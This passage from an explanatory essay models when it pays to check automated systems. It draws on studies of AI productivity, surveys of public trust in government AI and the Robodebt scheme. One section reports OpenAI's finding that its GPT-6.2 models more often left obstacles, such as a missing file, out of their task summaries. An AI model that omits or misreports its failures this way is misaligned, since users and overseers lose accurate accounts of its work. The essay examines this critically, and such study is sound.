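| 99.5% (the owner's belief) | +$5,750 | +$7,500 |

The owner stops checking and expects to be $1,750 better off, but ends up $9,500 worse off. The only error in the calculation is the reliability figure.

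Overestimating the system's reliability inflates the apparent value of checked use by $1,250 and of unchecked use by $12,500. The second figure is ten times the first because checking removes nine errors in ten, so the system's reliability matters much less to a person who checks. Over-trust therefore makes the system look more valuable and checking look like a waste of time.

### Where the choice changes

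Checking is worthwhile when the expected loss it prevents exceeds its cost, or (1 − *p*)*dL* > *c*. The error rate, 1 − *p*, must therefore be above *c* / (*dL*) = 4 / 450, or about 0.89%.

Unchecked use is better than working by hand when *s* > (1 − *p*)*L*, so the error rate must be below *s* / *L* = 10 / 500, or 2%. Checked use is better than working by hand when the error rate is below (*s* − *c*) / ((1 − *d*)*L*) = 6 / 50, or 12%.

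With these numbers, the owner should use the system without checking its work if it errs less than 0.89% of the time, check its work if it errs between 0.89% and 12% of the time, and sort the invoices by hand if it errs more often than that. A false belief about the error rate does damage only if it leads the owner to choose the wrong option. An owner who thinks the rate is 4% when it is 3% will check either way and lose nothing. If an uncaught error cost only $100, checking would not pay until the error rate reached 4.4%, so the owner would be right not to check a system that errs 3% of the time.

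In the model, the owner makes no mistakes when sorting by hand. If the owner actually gets 1% of invoices wrong, the system is worth $5 more per invoice than the formulas give, with or without checking. Unchecked use at 97% accuracy then breaks even with working by hand. Checking is still worth $9.50 more per invoice than not checking.

The model also assumes that errors are spread evenly, although real errors often cluster. If all 30 errors were among 200 unusual invoices, the owner could check only those. That would cost $800, leave three errors and bring the total value to $7,700, which is better than checking everything. But the owner would need to know which invoices were risky, and people who judge a system as a whole don't know that.

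### Why experience may not correct the mistake

The owner may not find out how unreliable the system is, because many tax errors stay hidden. A shop that overpays, for example, rarely hears about it. The system makes 30 errors in 1,000 invoices, and each costs $500. Suppose that only one uncaught error in ten surfaces. The owner then sees three errors and concludes that the system is 99.7% reliable. This is better than the 99.5% they had assumed, so they feel vindicated. Judging by those three errors, the system appears to have earned them $8,500.

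An owner who checks every invoice sees about 27 errors from the same system and concludes, almost correctly, that it is about 97% reliable. Each of the two owners could cite 1,000 invoices in support of their own practice. People's existing beliefs affect whether they check, which affects the evidence they get.

This loop can break when enough errors surface. If a share *v* of uncaught errors surfaces, the apparent error rate is *v*(1 − *p*), and the owner has reason to start checking once it passes 0.89%. With a true error rate of 3%, this happens when about 30% of errors surface. Over-trust therefore tends to correct itself where mistakes are obvious, as when a navigation app leads a driver into a dead end, but it can last a long time in tax, medicine or law, where mistakes are easier to miss. If only one error in ten surfaces, the system could be wrong almost 9% of the time, and lose the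 owner about $34,000 per 1,000 invoices, before the visible errors gave any reason to check. Even 1,000 invoices without a visible error would allow a true error rate of up to 3% in this case, by the 3/*n* rule.

Excessive suspicion is easier to correct than excessive trust, provided that the person still uses the system. An owner who checks a system that is 99.8% reliable will find about two errors in 1,000 invoices and can then decide to stop checking. But someone who refuses to use the system learns as little about it as someone who never checks it. If the system is 97% reliable, that person misses out on the $4,500 they would gain by using it and checking its work, and they won't learn this from experience.

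Checking therefore also gives the owner information about the system, a benefit that the formulas leave out. Checking 100 invoices picked at random costs $400. At the true error rate, it would expose two or three errors on average, with about a 94% chance of exposing at least one. An owner who believed the system was 99.5% reliable would expect fewer than one. Finding one error would prove little, but finding three should make the owner reconsider how reliable the system is.

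### When the system leaves out what went wrong

Users also learn about problems from the system's own account of its work, especially when they give an AI agent a long task and read only the summary, so omissions in the summary can be harmful. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In two tests, however, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report on the models, discusses the problem in a section called "Blocker Deception".

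Suppose the shop owner asks an agent to add up a year's invoices from twelve monthly folders, and it can't open the one for March. The owner can fix this in a minute if the summary mentions it, but otherwise gets a plausible total that covers only eleven months. In the model, an omission reduces *v*, the share of errors that surface, and raises *c*, because the owner has to search for a problem that the agent could have reported.

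OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Two tests can't establish how often the omissions occur in ordinary work, but they show that a newer and generally more capable model can be worse at reporting its own failures. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes commentary on AI, is more pessimistic about the tests where the scores stayed level. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), he expects such tests to become more misleading over time and the challenge to grow, so he takes similar scores to mean that developers are falling behind.

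### Costs that come later

Some costs of relying on a system build up slowly, such as the loss of practice that Bainbridge described in plant operators. In the model, this loss lowers *d*, the share of errors that checks catch, because checking the system's work takes much of the same skill as doing it by hand. If the shop owner's checks catch 50% of errors instead of 90%, checked use at 97% reliability goes from a gain of $4,500 to a loss of $1,500. Checked use is worth less than working by hand once *d* drops below 60%.

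Lost skill can also make the system look better. Suppose that sorting an invoice by hand used to take $15 worth of the owner's time, and the system cut this to $5, which is the $10 saving. After two years without practice, the owner would need $25 worth of time to do it by hand. The apparent saving has doubled to $20, although the system hasn't improved. Even with $15 per invoice in expected losses from errors, unchecked use now beats working by hand by $5. Yet each invoice now costs the owner $20 in time and errors, compared with $15 before adopting the system. Dependence is hard to see in a cost-benefit assessment because the comparison with working by hand is accurate on the day the owner makes it, but doesn't show that the owner's ability to work by hand has declined.

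Microsoft Research warns of this kind of loss in AI at work, citing studies in which people who used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) put less effort into critical thinking and retained less of what they wrote or read. The warning about long-term decline goes further than these findings, since remembering less of one document is different from losing a skill over several years. Some skills are also not worth keeping. The owner loses little by forgetting how to sort invoices if the system is reliable, will remain available at a similar price, and rarely needs checking. But these conditions are all predictions, and the time saved today is not evidence of whether they will hold.

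### Costs that other people bear

The shop owner eventually pays for the errors, whether or not they notice them. If a bookkeeper uses the same system for clients, the bookkeeper keeps the time saved and pays for one uncaught error in ten, while the clients pay for the rest.

| At 97% reliability, per 1,000 invoices | Bookkeeper | Clients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With checking | +$5,850 | −$1,350 | +$4,500 |
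| Without checking | +$8,500 | −$13,500 | −$5,000 |

The bookkeeper does better without checking, even if they know exactly how often the system is wrong, so more accurate beliefs about its reliability would not help. The clients could object, but they see a finished tax return and may not know that the bookkeeper used an automated system. An agency that uses automation on the public can be in the same position as the bookkeeper, and some agencies have kept faulty systems for years while people were harmed by the wrong decisions.

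Software teams offer some evidence that this happens in practice. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes records that the company Faros AI collected on the work of 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than those gains. Reviewers, users and colleagues who fix bugs would bear much of this burden. The review also cites a 2025 survey by the research programme DORA in which most developers felt that AI had boosted them, while Faros's records showed that code reviews were taking much longer.

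However, a cost that grows faster than a gain isn't necessarily larger. Suppose AI cuts a developer's 20 hours of coding by 10% and raises a colleague's two hours of reviewing by 50%. The percentage change in reviewing is five times as large, but the team has saved two hours and lost only one. The records also lack a randomly chosen comparison group, so other changes at these companies may have contributed to the bugs. Researchers would have to convert the gains, reviews, bugs and incidents into a common unit, such as hours or money, to tell whether the teams benefited overall.

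### Can people tell how much time AI saves them?

Users can misjudge even the saving *s*, which seems the easiest part of the sum to get right because they experience it directly. In a trial in early 2025, experienced programmers were wrong about whether AI was saving them time. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to complete 246 real tasks in large software projects that they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

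The developers predicted that AI would cut their task time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Outside experts' predictions were further off, with economists expecting a 39% reduction and machine-learning experts expecting 38%.

The developers could choose whether to use AI when the researchers allowed it. If they had wanted only to finish quickly, and had judged correctly when AI would help, having the option should not have slowed them down. They may have had other reasons to use it, such as making the work less tiring or learning a new tool. Those reasons could explain the slowdown, but not the developers' belief that AI had saved time.

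The measured times came from the developers' own reports of how long they had spent on each task, so they had the raw data but nothing to compare it with. Each developer did a task only once, with or without AI, and could only imagine how long it would have taken the other way. Anyone who asks a chatbot to draft a letter also has to guess how long it would have taken to write it themselves.

The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues investigated 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed, unclear or no evidence for the other ten. Many of the explanations they supported were specific to experts working on mature projects with strict quality standards, and they didn't conclude that AI slows programmers in general. Earlier experiments with simpler, artificial tasks had found large time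 savings.

The trial is also not direct evidence about passive acceptance, because these developers worked to high standards and a colleague usually reviewed their code before it became part of the project. It shows that people can misjudge the benefit of a system even when they examine its output carefully. Checking whether an answer is right does not tell them how long the work would have taken without the system.

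### What happened when the tools improved

The 2025 figure describes tools that are now long out of date. In August 2025, METR, the research organisation that ran the trial, began a larger study with more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part before. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time taken by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group.

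METR considers these figures very weak evidence and thinks they probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and the pay had fallen from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks where AI was not allowed. Some also ran several AI agents at once, or did other work while an agent was busy, which made their time hard to record.

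In a hypothetical example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI would save half an hour on each of nine tasks and nine hours on the tenth, for a total saving of 13.5%. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the study to avoid having to do it by hand, the researchers will measure a saving of only 5%.

The developers' reluctance to give up AI is hard to interpret. One compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. They might feel this way because AI now saves them a lot of time, because they have lost the habit of working without it, or because it makes the work more pleasant. Developers were also confident in 2025 that AI was saving them time. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than it had a year earlier, so their belief may have become true without their getting better at judging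 whether AI saves time.

People's estimates of AI's benefits have risen. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they predicted 2.5 for March 2027. Their answers were broadly consistent with one another, but they could all be too high. METR's staff reported the smallest change of any group in the survey, possibly because they knew about earlier gaps between perceived and actual gains. An early look at some respondents' public work also suggested that the highest estimates were exaggerated.

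The survey's 1.3 is for March 2025, during the original trial, in which AI slowed the experienced developers down. Both results can be true because the survey asked different people, and asked about value instead of speed. AI might let someone take on a project they couldn't have done alone, or add documentation they would otherwise have skipped. But value is even harder to judge than time, and output is a poor substitute for either. *Vibe Coding* mentions an internal study in which staff at Anthropic, the maker of the AI system Claude, reported large gains and also completed more code changes per day. The extra changes may be more useful work, or the same work split into smaller pieces.

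### Confidence and effort at work

Over-trust can affect a cost-benefit assessment only if it influences how much people check. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) examined this link by surveying 319 people who used generative AI for knowledge work. They gave 936 examples of how they had used it and reported when they thought critically about the task and how much effort this took. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, people who had more confidence in the AI put less effort into critical thinking. People who were more confident in their own abilities put in more, even though they found it harder.

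According to Microsoft Research, where most of the survey's researchers work, the survey also suggests that people may review AI output less critically when they see a task as low-stakes than when the stakes are higher.

All three results match the model's predictions. Confidence in the AI corresponds to a high estimate of *p*, which makes checking seem less worthwhile. Someone who knows a subject well catches more errors, so *d* is higher. Higher stakes raise *L*. This suggests that people's checking responds at least roughly to costs and benefits.

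The survey doesn't show whether they got the balance right. Lee and colleagues relied on people's own accounts of their thinking, and someone who trusts a system may not notice that they have stopped questioning it. The link between confidence and effort could also run in either direction. People might check less because they are confident, or become confident because they check less and so see fewer errors, as the shop owner did. Some of the confidence was presumably justified. A worker who has tested an AI on 500 routine emails has good reason to put less thought into the next one, and the survey can't distinguish this worker from someone whose confidence is misplaced.

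### When is it sensible not to check?

On a rival view, people who accept wrong answers are often making a reasonable choice about effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from a correct answer, though not necessarily consciously, so over-reliance isn't an unavoidable flaw in human thinking. They tested this account in five experiments with a total of 731 people recruited online.

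Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The mazes measured 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw a highlighted path as an explanation. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could spot the error.

Without explanations, people accepted more wrong suggestions in the medium mazes than in the easy ones, as we would expect if they avoided checks that took more effort. The highlighted path made no clear difference in easy and medium mazes but reduced over-reliance in the hardest ones, where it saved the most work. Written explanations, such as "left, up, right", were tedious to follow and did no better than no explanation. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, which made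 errors obvious. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion.

In an experiment with 114 people, participants also accepted fewer wrong AI suggestions when the bonus for each correct answer was 50 cents rather than 1 cent. By a rough calculation, skipping the check might have been reasonable for the smaller bonus. If the AI is wrong about one time in five, a perfect check adds about a fifth of the bonus to expected earnings, which is 0.2 cents or 10 cents. Checking meant tracing a path through a maze of 2,500 squares, which few people could do in half a second. At the studies' usual pay of $4 for 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute, half a second is about all the time the check is worth for the small bonus, compared with half a minute for the large one.

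In most of the experiments, participants earned the same amount whether their answers were right or wrong. The same is true of many laboratory studies of over-reliance, and some participants may have followed bad advice because they had little to lose. But this can't explain all such behaviour. Marcoccia's participants kept giving an AI's wrong answers even when each one cost them 10 cents, although money did make them more careful.

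The experiments also made the AI easier to judge than usual. Before the main task, participants practised with it and learned after each maze whether their answer was right, so they saw it fail about as often as it would later. This gave them a fair idea of *p* in the model. Someone who has never checked a chatbot's answers lacks that knowledge, and may badly underestimate the risk of error when deciding whether checking is worth the effort.

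People can respond sensibly to costs and benefits and still be wrong about how reliable the system is. If the cost of an uncaught error rises from $500 to $1,000, checking becomes worthwhile at error rates above 0.44%, so the shop owner who believes the system is 99.5% reliable starts to check. This owner has responded to higher stakes just as the people in the maze experiment did. But at the true error rate of 3%, the owner should have been checking whenever an uncaught error cost more than about $150. The maze experiments show that over-reliance falls when checking becomes easier or more rewarding, but not that people check as much as they should.

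It is sensible not to check when *c* > (1 − *p*)*dL*, if the person uses realistic figures and counts losses to everyone affected. This condition holds in much everyday use. If the shop owner's system really were 99.5% reliable, checking every invoice would waste $1,750 per 1,000.

When a system's answers aren't worth checking, the system may not be worth using either. Suppose checking an invoice for a $500 error took $14 of the owner's time and prevented an average loss of $13.50. The owner would be right not to check, but unchecked use would still lose $5 per invoice compared with sorting by hand. The same happens if the owner knows too little about tax to catch more than a fifth of the errors, since a $4 check then prevents an average loss of only $3. In both cases the best choice is to do the work by hand or pay someone competent to do it. People easily overlook this option when they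 ask only whether the system's answer is worth checking.

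## How do citizens weigh automation used by their government?

A voter can't check a tax office's system and act on the results, as the shop owner could with some invoices. Most voters know only their own case and what the government, journalists or critics tell them, so their opinion of the system depends on which drawbacks they have heard about. Survey experiments can test how much opinions change when people hear about more of these drawbacks.

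### Government AI as delegation

The most direct test is a UK survey experiment based on principal-agent theory, which studies what happens when one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent) that often knows more about it. Voters delegate to governments, which can now delegate to AI systems. The researchers expected delegation to AI to cause three problems.

Assessability is whether people can understand how the system reaches its decisions. If a tax office can't explain why a program rejected a return, neither the taxpayer nor a minister can judge whether the rejection was justified.

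Dependency means that the government could not take the task back from the automated system. An agency that dismisses its experienced staff may have nobody left who can do the work or recognise a mistake. It may also come to depend on the company that sells the system. *AI, the Public Sector, and Policymaking* (2026) warns that this can give private vendors more information and power than the governments they serve.

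Contestability is whether a person can challenge a decision and get it changed. A formal right of appeal may be of little use if the official who hears the appeal only has time to confirm the system's answer.

The researchers call the overall danger "failure by success". A system saves money at first, so the agency uses it more widely and lets staff go. The savings hide the growing problems until the public notices them and support collapses. In the shop owner's model, lost expertise reduces the share of errors that checks catch, and difficult appeals reduce the share that surface. An agency that makes appeals harder will receive fewer of them, and could mistake the drop for a sign that its system is working well.

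### What happened when people read about the risks

The researchers recruited 1,201 people through an online panel, matched to the UK population by sex, age and political affiliation, and analysed the answers of 1,198. Each person read three short vignettes about how their country might handle tax returns, welfare applications and bail decisions. For each topic, the researchers randomly assigned them one of five versions. One described human officials, and another described an AI system and its benefits. The other three described the same benefits and each added a paragraph on dependency, contestability or assessability.

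After each vignette, participants rated their trust in government and their sense that people were losing control over important decisions, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The averages for the versions with risks are calculated from the study's statistical model.

| What people read about | Trust in government | Sense of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI and its benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
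| The same, plus dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| The same, plus contestability | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| The same, plus assessability | 2.66 | 5.43 |

Reading only about benefits raised trust by half a point. Adding any of the three risks then lowered it by about a full point, to below the level for human officials. The share of people whose sense of lost control was above the scale's midpoint was 45.4% for human officials and 81.6% for AI with the dependency risk.

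Even the version with only benefits made people feel less in control, perhaps because they inferred some dependency on AI without being told about it. In a pre-test with 301 other people, those who read only about benefits agreed more strongly than those who read about human officials that the government could no longer function without AI, by 0.81 points. For those who read about dependency, the difference was 1.57 points.

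Participants also said whether the government should use more AI, less AI or about the same amount. Among those who read about human officials, 45.4% wanted more. Only 23% did among those who read about AI's benefits, perhaps because the government in their vignette was already using it. Among those who read about a risk, between 65.6% and 70.5% wanted less AI, depending on the risk. The study's overall totals imply that only about a fifth of answers to the vignettes about human officials and AI's benefits favoured less.

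Opinions also varied by task. According to the study's models, about 55% of people who read about human welfare officials wanted more AI, compared with 45% for tax and 32% for bail. The risks also damaged trust least in welfare. Dependency and contestability lowered trust only slightly compared with human officials, and neither difference was statistically significant.

### Which judgement is more accurate?

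In the experiment, people who heard only about benefits judged government AI much more favourably than people who also heard about a risk. This fits the idea that passive acceptance depends on costs staying hidden. But it doesn't show that the second group judged better, because the vignettes could have swayed people in either direction.

In the benefits-only version of the tax vignette, human officials were slow and made mistakes, while the AI found typing errors immediately, paid refunds faster and cut costs. The vignette mentioned no errors by the AI, so participants were comparing flawed officials with an apparently flawless machine, much as voters might after reading a government's announcement of a new system.

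The vignettes that included risks were harsh. In the dependency vignette for tax, staff had already lost their expertise, the system had made systematic errors with self-employed people's returns, and nobody could find the cause. The contestability vignette called the result "a dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". People who accepted these statements as facts had good reason to want less AI, but their answers don't show how they would react to a small chance of the same problems.

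To judge whether an automated system is worth having, citizens need to know how likely it is to fail. Suppose a tax system saves £20 million a year, but in any year has a probability *q* of failing in a way that nobody can quickly repair and that costs £100 million. Its expected value in millions of pounds is 20 − 100*q*, so it is worth having only if *q* is below 20%. If *q* is 5%, a voter who has heard only about the savings is right to support the system, but only by luck, and a voter who rejects it after reading about a failure and treating it as typical is wrong. If *q* is 30%, the second voter is right, though neither voter knows *q*.

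The experiment also lacked a version in which human officials were impossible to challenge or gave no reasons for their decisions. People might have reacted just as strongly to that, so it is unclear how much of the fall in trust was a reaction to AI and how much to bad administration.

The researchers also didn't follow anyone's opinion over time. They used the risk paragraphs to imitate what people might learn as government AI spreads. This tests whether knowing about the risks would reduce support, but not whether the public would learn about them, or whether years of faster refunds would make people more forgiving.

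### Support without trust

People may also support a system that they don't fully trust. *Exploring the artificial intelligence "Trust paradox"* (Kreps, George and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,008 Americans in October 2022. Participants read about imaginary uses of AI in armed drones, surgery, police surveillance, self-driving cars and social media moderation. The descriptions varied in how much control humans kept, how accurate the system was and who regulated it. Participants then rated their support for each use and their trust in it on five-point scales.

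Average support was higher than average trust in all five areas. With both scales rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the gap was largest for police surveillance, at 0.059, and smallest for social media moderation, at 0.045. Kreps and colleagues use the term "trust paradox" for this willingness to support AI that people don't trust.

The gap is smaller than its name suggests. A difference of 0.05 is a fifth of one step on the original five-point scale. It could arise if one rating in five was one step higher for support than for trust and the rest were equal. The gap was about the same whether humans kept full control (0.052) or the machine had full autonomy (0.049), so people may rate support slightly higher than trust whatever the subject. The survey did not ask about technology without AI, so it cannot rule this out.

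Stated accuracy had a larger effect. Describing a system as correct 99% of the time instead of 85% raised both support and trust by almost 0.4 of a step, about twice the gap between support and trust. Participants saw only a description of the system, so the result shows how much a claim of accuracy can raise support and trust before anyone tests it.

In a second experiment, Kreps and colleagues looked for beliefs that might explain people's attitudes. Four were linked to support: that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, that it can do some jobs efficiently in place of people, that safeguards will improve, and that anyone who doesn't use it will miss out. Expecting the technology to be transparent was not significantly linked to support. The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so people may have adopted some of them to justify a view they already held.

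People can support an automated system without trusting it, which is a paradox only if support should follow from trust. *Beyond the machine* describes this as a tension between people's calculation of risks and benefits and their underlying reservations about issues such as privacy, bias and control. A voter who thinks that one police camera alert in five is wrong might still support the cameras because they assume an officer will check each alert. That support rests partly on trust in the officer, so the police would be wrong to treat it as confidence in the cameras.

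Acceptance is even weaker evidence of trust when people have no alternative, as when a tax office processes every return automatically. A government can't cite high usage of such a system as proof of public confidence, because people have to use it whether or not they trust it.

People can also support automation because they don't expect it to harm them. Police surveillance was the most popular of the five uses, perhaps because most respondents pictured the cameras catching someone else. Kreps and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, majority support for a system would be weak evidence of how much it harms the minority it wrongly identifies.

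### Promised results and a final say

Three experiments at Radboud University in the Netherlands tested whether people object to algorithms themselves or respond to what the algorithms offer. In total, 1,192 UK residents imagined that either an algorithm or a human expert was investing their money or choosing someone for them to date. The expected benefit was either high (a 20% return or a 92% match with a possible partner) or low (a 2% return or a 57% match). Some participants could reject the decision and others could not. The table shows how much they accepted the decision, on a scale from 1 to 7.

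| Experiment | Low benefit | High benefit | No final say | Final say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First investment experiment | 4.68 | 5.32 | 4.58 | 5.41 |
| Second investment experiment | 4.44 | 4.93 | 4.32 | 5.04 |
| Dating experiment | 3.82 | 4.96 | 3.93 | 4.87 |

Whether a human or an algorithm made the decision mattered much less. The researchers compared the two six times, on acceptance of the decision and of whoever made it. Only two comparisons showed a significant preference for the human, and both differences were under half a point. Gabi Schaap, one of the researchers, says in AIhub's *Benefits and control influence the acceptance of automated decision-making* (2023) that for many people the choice is "yet another cost-benefit analysis".

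In the investment experiments, giving investors the final say increased their acceptance more than a tenfold rise in the expected return did. A taxpayer can't decline an assessment the way an investor can decline advice, and the nearest substitute is an effective appeal. The findings therefore suggest that weak appeals would reduce support for an automated system even if it performed well. This evidence is indirect because nobody in the experiments was dealing with the state.

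The 20% return was also about twice what the global stock market had recently earned in an average year. Promising it made participants more willing to accept the decision, although real investors should be suspicious of such a promise. This wasn't gullibility, because participants had no reason to doubt a figure the researchers had told them to imagine. But an agency that overstates its system's success rate may win acceptance in the same way, and few citizens could check the claim.

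In *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) had 841 people choose directly between a human and an algorithm in three further experiments. In the first, 211 people chose an adviser for a stock market investment on a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). The average was 3.75, not significantly different from the neutral midpoint of 4. Across the experiments, benefits and control both influenced people's choices, but people weighed them differently in finance and in dating.

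### How opinions vary with the task

A 2025 survey experiment with 2,100 participants in Hungary found more resistance to automation. People considered decisions with human involvement more trustworthy than AI-based ones in medical diagnosis, hiring and transport, but not in financial investment. The difference was smaller among people with a good understanding of AI, few worries about privacy or an open personality.

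The Hungarian and Radboud results conflict less than they appear to. Both studies found little or no general preference for humans in investment, where people can measure success in money. The Radboud researchers also described the human and the algorithm as performing equally well. When a survey doesn't state performance, people have to guess it, so some apparent dislike of machines may be an assumption that machines do the job worse.

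It is less clear whether people are warier when more is at stake. *Demographic influences on trust in artificial intelligence across cognitive domains* summarises earlier research as showing that people are more confident in AI for low-stakes or computational tasks and more sceptical of it in health care and criminal justice. In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) found a different pattern among 1,491 people from a nationally representative US panel. Some participants read about advances in AI and others read about scientific advances that did not involve it. Participants trusted the AI advances less, but the gap was smallest in medicine and largest in personal relationships.

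The choice of examples may explain part of this. The medical text described an algorithm that detects cervical cancer in images, while the one on relationships described chatbots as romantic companions. Many people would welcome the algorithm and dislike the companions without having any view about high and low stakes. The ASCO Post's *Most People Trust AI Less Than Physicians, Survey Finds* reports a similar split within medicine, from two US surveys in which most people were reluctant to use AI to diagnose their own condition but saw potential for it to help diagnose cancer. "Health care" is therefore too broad a category to predict what people will accept, and "government" probably is too.

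In American research on public trust, institutions generally lost trust when people associated them with AI, but government agencies gained a little, which puzzled the researchers. People may already consider government slow and expect AI to help, as those who read about welfare officials in the UK experiment seem to have done.

International research is thinner. In *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making*, Marmolejo-Ramos, Marrone and colleagues studied 1,921 people from 20 countries. That averages 96 per country, which is too few to rank countries by trust, since even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Araujo, Brosius and colleagues (2023) studied more people per country, 6,643 across ten European countries, and found that trust and political attitudes were linked to people's views of automated decisions in the media.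 If the same holds for public services, two citizens with the same information about a benefits system could still disagree about it because one trusts the government and the other doesn't.

### Is the public too trusting or too wary?

Americans sound wary of AI in general polls. The Manila Times (2026) reports Pew Research Center figures showing that the share of US adults more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023. More now expect AI to affect their lives and society negatively than positively.

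HumanXAI's *The Trust Paradox* (2026) describes a Quinnipiac University poll in which 76% of Americans trusted AI rarely or only sometimes, and 21% trusted it most or almost all of the time. Yet the share who had never used AI tools fell to 27%, from 33% in an earlier poll. Since about 73% had used AI and only 21% trusted it at least most of the time, at least half of Americans must have used it without trusting it that much.

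These people may be consistent. Someone who trusts a chatbot "only sometimes" may use it for recipes but check its answers about tax, which would be well-calibrated trust. Others may distrust AI in general and still accept its answers without checking, as the students in Skitka's flight simulation did with an aid whose reliability they underestimated. The pollsters didn't ask what people did with the answers, so the results can't separate these groups.

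The evidence suggests that whether the public is wary or receptive depends on the use and on what people have just heard. Many people are uneasy about AI in general but will accept a particular system that promises good results, especially if they keep some control. Their general unease therefore does little to stop them from trusting a specific public system too much, particularly if they don't recognise it as AI or the agency hasn't disclosed its failures.

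None of these surveys can show that citizens over-trust government automation, because none compares citizens' expectations with a real system's performance. Researchers could make that comparison by choosing a public system that auditors have tested and asking people how many of every hundred decisions they think it gets wrong. They would also need to ask the same question about the officials it replaced. A citizen who expects five errors from the system and ten from the officials has good reason to support the system, but that support would be mistaken if an audit had found eight errors from the system and three from the officials.

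## What did it cost when faulty public systems were accepted for years?

Official inquiries in Australia, Britain and the Netherlands have investigated three public systems under which innocent people lost money, and in Britain sometimes their freedom, for years before anyone in charge stopped it. Inquiries study disasters, so these cases can't show how often public automation fails. But they let voters compare a system's promised benefits with its actual costs, which they can rarely do.

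### Robodebt

In 2015 Australia's Department of Human Services began to automate the recovery of welfare overpayments, in a scheme that critics named Robodebt. A computer compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their tax records. If the two didn't match and the person couldn't supply details, the system used income averaging, which spread the income on the tax record evenly over the fortnights it covered, often a whole year, and treated the result as the person's earnings in each one.

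A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this produced false debts. The benefit is $500 a fortnight, reduced by 50 cents for each dollar a claimant earns above $100 that fortnight. A student earns nothing for 13 fortnights and correctly receives $500 in each. She then leaves benefits and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the next 13. Her tax record shows $26,000 for the year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

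| The student's 13 fortnights on benefits | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit due in total | $6,500 | $650 |
| Debt | $0 | $5,850 |

Averaging would have given the right answer for someone who earned $1,000 every fortnight. But people often claim benefits because their earnings have stopped or become irregular. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed the scheme for a royal commission (a powerful public inquiry), writes in The Conversation that the method was especially unsuitable for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. Even Whiteford, who warned about averaging in 2017, had assumed that the government was more competent than it was. He told ANU Reporter that he had thought at the time, "they can't possibly have done that".

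Before Robodebt, officials had treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate, but under the scheme the person who received the notice had to disprove the debt. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's banking regulator, the scheme covered overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, so someone might need payslips from more than five years earlier. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, or about $2,000 each. Some presumably trusted the government's calculation. Others may have doubted it but had no records, or paid because debt collectors were pursuing them.

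The government's own lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that using averages in this way did not comply with the law. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that numerous tribunal decisions rejected income averaging while the scheme was running, but each decision settled only one person's case. The government kept relying solely on averaging until November 2019. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended that the tribunal's successor publish decisions with wider implications, and that the department responsible for social security policy set up a system for identifying them.

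### What Robodebt was supposed to save

The Robodebt scheme was meant to raise $1.7 billion, according to Eureka Street. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* gives $1.5 billion over five years for the package of measures that included the scheme. The royal commission estimated that the scheme instead cost $971 million to run, suspend and wind back, or $565 million after savings, according to the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. Those figures imply savings of about $406 million.

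That estimate dates from 2023, before the largest compensation payment. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a new settlement worth up to $548.5 million. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, it consists of $475 million in compensation, $13.5 million in legal costs and up to $60 million for administration.

| Item | Millions of Australian dollars |
|---|---|
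| Running, suspending and winding back the scheme | 971 |
| Estimated savings | −406 |
| Net cost as estimated in 2023 | 565 |
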